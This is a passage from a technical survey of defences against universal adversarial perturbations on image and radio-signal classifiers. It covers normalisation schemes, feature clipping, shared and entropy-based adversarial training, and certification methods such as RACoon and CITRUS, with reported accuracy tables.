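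*MedBN* (2024) replaces the mean with the median, which a few extreme values can't move far. If 10% of a normally distributed feature's values are shifted upwards, the mean moves by a tenth of the shift, but the median moves by at most 0.14 standard deviations, however large the shift. When the shift is much smaller than the standard deviation, the median also moves by about a tenth of the shift, so it gives no extra protection against a weak perturbation.

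Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, pull the estimated means towards zero, which reduces the average error of estimating many means at once. They prove that this advantage persists under attack, but they model the attack as random noise with a mean of zero. A universal perturbation v is the same every time, so its mean is v. When every input carries it, pulling the estimate towards zero slightly weakens the defence, because the layer then subtracts less than the whole shift.

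Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough attacks in this group, in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*. Their network stores separate normalisation statistics for clean images and for three types of perturbation, each limited by a different norm. A small extra network estimates the input's type and weights the four normalised versions accordingly. Liu and colleagues train on attacked images and test with gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. They report accuracy 10 to 20 percentage points above that of earlier defences against the same three types. All the perturbations were tailored to single images. The training on attacked images may account for much of the robustness.

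### Features of unit length

A network can rescale its features instead of its input. Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution*, tried two designs. The simpler one divides the feature vector in the last hidden layer by its length and multiplies it by a constant before computing the class scores. The second, compact convolution, does the same to each small patch that a filter covers, in every layer.

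Dividing a linear unit's output by the norm of its input leaves an attack's share of that output unchanged, although some researchers argue that this normalisation weakens attacks in high dimensions. Adding η to the input x changes the output by w·η, which can grow in proportion to the number of coordinates n. Dividing by ‖x + η‖ reduces this growth to √n, but also shrinks the genuine part of the output, w·x, by the same factor. Rescaling an input likewise leaves r unchanged.

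If the output layer has no constant terms, rescaling the final features of a trained network changes none of its predictions, so this design can help only by changing what the network learns. A universal perturbation can still succeed if it adds roughly the same features to every image. Once the added feature vector is longer than the original ones, the rescaled features of all images lie in a cone around the added vector, as with inputs on the unit sphere.

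Compact convolution can even amplify a faint pattern. The preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each pixel, so a uniform mid-grey patch becomes zero and stays zero after normalisation. Adding 10/255 to each of the 27 values in a 3 by 3 colour patch gives it a length of only 0.20. Compact convolution then divides the patch by its length plus 0.01, the constant that Ranjan and colleagues use, which raises the length to 0.95, just under the maximum of 1.

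Both designs looked very robust at first against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, accuracy under FGSM was 14.3% for an ordinary network, 63.7% with unit-length features and 69.7% with compact convolution. Raising the limit eightfold, from 2/255 to 16/255, lowered each design's accuracy by only about eight percentage points. Such a slow decline is suspicious because it suggests that the gradient no longer points towards the nearest errors.

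A stronger attack in the same paper confirms the suspicion. The table compares the average perturbation lengths found by *DeepFool* and the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, relative to image length. The C&W figures are based on an average image length of 28.9, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | *DeepFool* | C&W attack | C&W success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Unit-length features | 28.5% | 2.5% | 94.3% |
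| Compact convolution | 54.9% | 1.2% | 99.95% |

*DeepFool* and C&W find perturbations of roughly the same length for the ordinary network. For compact convolution, *DeepFool* overestimates the necessary length by a factor of about 45. Unit-length features may give some protection, since the C&W perturbations were 2.6 times as long as for the ordinary network, but far less than *DeepFool* suggested. On ImageNet, unit-length features raised clean accuracy from 60.5% to 68.8%, while accuracy under a one-step attack of size 1/255 rose only from 10.1% to 13.9%.

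### Clipping large features

The best-tested defence of this kind is against universal patches, which replace part of an image instead of adding to all of it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses both methods to attack the image-and-text model CLIP. It writes an image x with an added vector δ as x + δ, and an image with a patch as m⊙Δ + (1 − m)⊙x, where m is a mask that marks the patch, Δ is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

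Many image networks average their final features over all positions before choosing a class. A patch that covers 5% of the picture directly affects only a few positions, so it can win only by producing very large features there. Yu and colleagues limit the length of the feature vector f at each position to α times the average length over all positions:

g = (f / ‖f‖) · min(‖f‖, α · average length).

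Suppose 48 of 49 positions have features of length 1 and the patch produces one of length 60. Without clipping, the patch outweighs the other positions combined, which total 48. The average length is 2.2, so clipping with α = 1 reduces the patch's features to that length. The network clips features after each of its main blocks. This adds no weights to train, but the stored batch-normalisation statistics need updating.

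Yu and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and optimised the patches through the clipping layers. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with α = 1.1 and a patch aimed at the class "toaster".

| Network | Clean, undefended | Clean, clipped | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
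| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

*PatchGuard* (2020) instead masks the small region with the most evidence for each class. In the same test on ResNet-50, it kept 33.8% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, both defences kept about 55%.

Clipping relies on the attack being concentrated in one place. With a second patch attack and α = 1.0, ResNet-50's accuracy was 58.3% against a square patch and 55.4% against one of the same area that was four times as wide as it was high. A perturbation spread over the whole image may not create any unusually large features. If it increases the feature norm at every position by the same factor, the average norm rises by that factor too, and clipping removes no more than it would from a clean image. The follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025),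 also addresses patches.

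## Training against universal perturbations and certifying their absence

Most normalisation leaves a universal perturbation largely intact, so researchers have also tried to change what the network learns. One approach is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed images with their correct labels. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network this way, using a precomputed set of universal perturbations, the fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

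### One perturbation for a group of images

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suspect that such networks overfit to the fixed set of vectors. Computing a new universal vector at every training step would avoid this, but it would take far too long because each vector needs many images. Their method finds a vector for a small group of images instead. On CIFAR-10, one step of the most successful version works like this:

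1. Split a batch of 128 images into two groups of 64.
2. For each group, take four gradient steps to find one perturbation that raises the group's average loss, within a maximum-norm limit.
3. Add the perturbation to every image in the group, and update the network to lower a weighted average of the losses on perturbed and clean images.

Images stop influencing the vector once the attack has succeeded on them, as in the averaged gradient attack of 2020. Here, the attack counts as successful when the probability of the correct class falls below 0.2.

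For any network and length limit, the losses have a fixed order:

average loss without an attack ≤ average loss under the worst universal vector ≤ average loss under the worst separate vectors.

The worst-case loss under a universal perturbation is at least the loss on clean images, because the attacker may add zero. It is at most the worst-case loss when each image gets its own perturbation, because an attacker with separate vectors could use the same one every time. Ordinary adversarial training uses separate vectors, so it prepares the network for a stronger attacker than necessary. Sharing a vector among more images brings the training loss closer to the universal one and takes almost the same amount of computation.

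To test the networks, the researchers searched for the smallest maximum-norm limit at which one vector caused errors on 75% of images. They narrowed the limit over ten steps, running a gradient attack at each step. A better attack might succeed with a smaller vector, so the results are upper bounds on the true threshold. Limits are on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the last column gives r for a vector that changes every pixel value by the full limit.

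| Network | Clean accuracy | Limit for 75% errors | Largest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93% | 14.9 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, shared, no accuracy lost | 93% | 22.7 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, shared | 90% | 44.1 | 33% |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary training | 78% | 8.4 | 7% |
| ImageNet subset, shared, no accuracy lost | 78% | 15.0 | 12% |
| ImageNet subset, shared | 73% | 25.6 | 20% |

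The necessary perturbation thus became about three times as large for a loss of three to five percentage points in accuracy. The ImageNet figures, which cover 200 classes, are less certain because the attack took only 20 gradient steps at each limit, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary adversarial training did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, where its limit was about 5 lower at the same accuracy. The 2017 defence did worse at every level of accuracy and took 16 times as long per pass through the training data.

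The difference between the two kinds of training was larger on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The attacker wanted one vector that made the network output the same false scene for every picture, with 95% of pixels matching. To achieve this, the attacker needed a size limit of 20 for the vector on the undefended network, 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training and 112 after shared training, though the test used only 16 images. Both defended networks scored about 45% on the usual accuracy measure, compared with 49% for the undefended network.

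The order was reversed for perturbations tailored to single images, with limits of 11 for ordinary adversarial training and 5.9 for shared training. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a tailored perturbation can erase edges in its image, whereas a universal one can only add new patterns. Shared training mainly teaches the network to resist added patterns.

### Training on low-entropy images

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) builds on the finding that images with a targeted universal perturbation had unusually low entropy in a network's deep layers, which suggests that a few features dominated the prediction. The entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k, where the p_k are a layer's activations converted by the softmax function into positive shares that add up to 1. Four equal activations have an entropy of 1.39, while activations of 8, 1, 1 and 1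 have an entropy of only 0.02 because the first receives almost the whole total.

The defence needs a trained network and at most 5% of the training images. For each image, it takes gradient steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, keeping the change to the image within a maximum norm of 10/255. It then trains the network to classify both the original and the low-entropy version correctly. It doesn't need universal perturbations or knowledge of the attacker's target class.

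The researchers attacked seven image networks with the averaged gradient method of 2020, using eight target classes for each. The defence reduced the average target rate, excluding images of the target class, from 79.4% to 2.8%, and reduced accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. However, they had computed these vectors for the networks before the defence changed them. They then repeated the attack on six of the defended networks, which gives a better estimate of the protection against an informed attacker. The average target rate was 23.6%, and the highest was 40.9%.

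Another test let the attacker keep the entropy high while computing the vector, and the target rate on the defended ResNet50 stayed at about 0.1%. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors appear to have been computed on the undefended network. The test also gave 0.1% with the entropy term switched off, whereas repeating the ordinary attack on the defended network gave 11.5%.

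Sun and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit on ResNet50, again with vectors computed for the original network. The defence reduced the target rate from 27.4% to zero at 5/255 and from 91.3% to 11.5% at 15/255. Untargeted vectors were harder to stop, probably because they don't lower the entropy as clearly. Their average fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, but was still 55.9% on VGG19.

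TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, reduced the target rate to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points. Clipping large features, which works well against patches, left the target rate at 55.9%. This fits the earlier argument that a perturbation spread over the whole image need not produce unusually large features in any one place.

### Refusing doubtful signals

A classifier can also reject an input instead of labelling it. In their radio experiments, Zhang and colleagues pass the features from a network's last hidden layer to a support vector machine, which scores each modulation type by comparing the features with those of stored training signals. A stored signal at distance D has a weight proportional to exp(−γD²). For γ = 0.01, this factor is 0.37 at a distance of 10 and 0.0001 at a distance of 30. A perturbation that moves the features of all signals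 far from the stored ones should therefore give every type a low score. The system rejects a signal if its highest score is below a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the unperturbed signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. Their attacker knew both classifiers and the threshold, and had to change the predicted type while keeping the highest score above the threshold. The system's advantage of nearly 20 percentage points at r = 0.30 is an average over ten universal vectors, and it was smaller for weaker perturbations.

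The attack algorithm counts a rejected signal as a failure, although rejection would be enough for a jammer who only wants to stop the receiver from identifying signals.

### Why separate guarantees are too pessimistic

A universal perturbation may exist even if every known attack fails to find one. Certification tries to rule this out by bounding the network's output for all perturbations within a limit. The usual method checks each input separately and counts the inputs that no permitted perturbation can cause the network to misclassify. The resulting guarantee also holds against universal perturbations, but it can be much weaker than necessary.

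Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of a number, the inputs are 0.5 and −0.5, and the attacker may add any number from −0.8 to 0.8. Adding −0.8 fools the classifier on the first input, and adding 0.8 fools it on the second, so checking each input separately certifies neither. A universal perturbation adds the same number to both inputs. It can't fool the classifier on both, because the number would have to be below −0.5 and also above 0.5. The worst-case accuracy under a universal perturbation is therefore 50%.

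Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, introduced the first certification method that takes the shared vector into account. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, explain the calculation for two inputs. For each input i, the verifier first finds a linear lower bound a_i + L_i·v on the correct class's lead, valid for every v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε. It then takes a weighted average of the two bounds, with weights λ₁ and λ₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. For every permitted v, this average is at least

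λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ − ε‖λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. If the expression is zero or more for some choice of weights, at least one of the two leads can't be negative, so no vector fools the network on both inputs.

In the example, a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = −1. Each input alone gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which proves nothing. With equal weights, L₁ and L₂ cancel and the result is 0.5. The more the inputs' vulnerable directions conflict, the more a joint calculation can improve on separate ones.

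### Verifiers that compare several inputs

For a larger batch, the verifier needs an upper bound on how many inputs one vector can affect. Zeng and colleagues combine linear bounds with mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation that allows yes-or-no variables. They also extend the result from a random batch to the whole population and bound the error.

The linear bounds are approximate because ReLU is not linear. The verifier replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. An exact calculation can need a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU on each input, so 10,000 ReLUs and five images can need up to 50,000 variables. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

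Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, reduces the approximation error by choosing the slopes of the lower lines jointly for all the inputs. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) adds branching, which splits the problem by whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case.

RABBit combines two ways of branching. The first splits all the inputs' calculations together, which accounts for the perturbation they share throughout, but with 1,000 subproblems and three inputs, each input's calculation gets only about 10 cases. The second splits each calculation separately, which allows about 333 cases per input but uses the links between inputs only at the start and in the final optimisation. RABBit was more precise than either method alone.

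*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that splits verification problems into cases based on the difference between a neuron's values for two inputs. SABRE solved more of 817 test problems than methods that split on individual neurons. It certifies global robustness, meaning that any two sufficiently similar inputs in a region produce similar outputs. This is stricter than resistance to universal vectors because it also limits perturbations tailored to each input. Fukuda and colleagues describe verification across several inputs as still much less explored than verification of single inputs.

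### Training a network that a verifier can certify

Certified training makes these proofs easier to find. A common method takes the box of all images within the limit around a training image and calculates the range of values each neuron could take. It then trains the network so that the correct class scores highest even in the worst case within those ranges. The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so the training restricts the network more than necessary and lowers its accuracy.

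*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) presents CITRUS, a training method that ignores perturbations harmful to only one image in a batch. The network therefore only needs to classify each image correctly under perturbations that fool it on at least one other image in the batch.

In each batch of five images, CITRUS finds a perturbation tailored to each image and adds it to the other four. It draws a small box around each of the 20 results and trains the network to classify everything in those boxes correctly. In the two-number example, the network would have to classify the input 0.5 correctly after 0.8 is added, which it already does. It would not have to do so after 0.8 is subtracted.

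Leaving out each image's own perturbation preserves much of the clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, including it lowered clean accuracy from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised certified accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

The small boxes don't cover every harmful vector, so training alone gives no guarantee of robustness. Xu and Singh certify the finished network by running RACoon on the test images in sets of five, which gives a guaranteed minimum number of correct predictions for each set under one shared vector. The average over all sets is a conservative lower bound on accuracy for the whole test set, because each set can have a different worst vector.

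| Dataset and limit (pixels from 0 to 1) | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified | Best earlier method, clean | Best earlier method, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.1% | 39.9% | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

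The earlier methods train against perturbations tailored to single images, and the table shows whichever had the highest certified accuracy in each case. CITRUS improves clean accuracy more than certified accuracy. Training a network with CITRUS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, and certifying a network on the test set took another 11 hours.

### Certified sizes and successful attacks

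On CIFAR-10, the certified limits are well below those at which attacks cause 75% errors. The networks differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Training | Limit (0–255 scale) | Errors without an attack | Errors under a universal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITRUS | 2 | 17% | at most 33% (proved) |
| CITRUS | 8 | 37% | at most 60% (proved) |
| Ordinary | 14.9 | 7% | 75% (found by attack) |
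| Shared adversarial | 44.1 | 10% | 75% (found by attack) |

A network's true threshold lies between the largest perturbation a verifier can rule out and the smallest one that succeeds in an attack. This range is wide for accurate networks. A network trained on universal perturbations by another method had a clean accuracy of 94.9%, but RACoon could guarantee an accuracy of only 1.5% at a limit of 8. Much of that gap probably comes from the verifier's approximations, since the attack search found no vector below 14.9 that caused 75% errors, even on the ordinary network.

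The certificates also cap the target rate. At a limit of 8, the CITRUS network still classifies at least 39.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At most 10% of the images belong to the target class, so at least 29.9% are assigned to other classes, and no vector within the limit can have a target rate above about 70%. For the network trained with a limit of 2, the cap is 43%.

The guarantees are strongest for handwritten digits. At a limit of 0.3, the same calculation gives a maximum target rate of 16% on MNIST, only slightly more than the share of the most common digit. A typical MNIST image has a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.33, so this limit allows vectors with r as high as 0.9.

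However, the certificates don't cover every vector of that length, because they limit the maximum norm. For the CIFAR-10 certificate at 8/255, r can be as high as 6% if the vector changes all pixels equally, but it must be below 0.11% to guarantee that a vector satisfies the limit whatever its direction.
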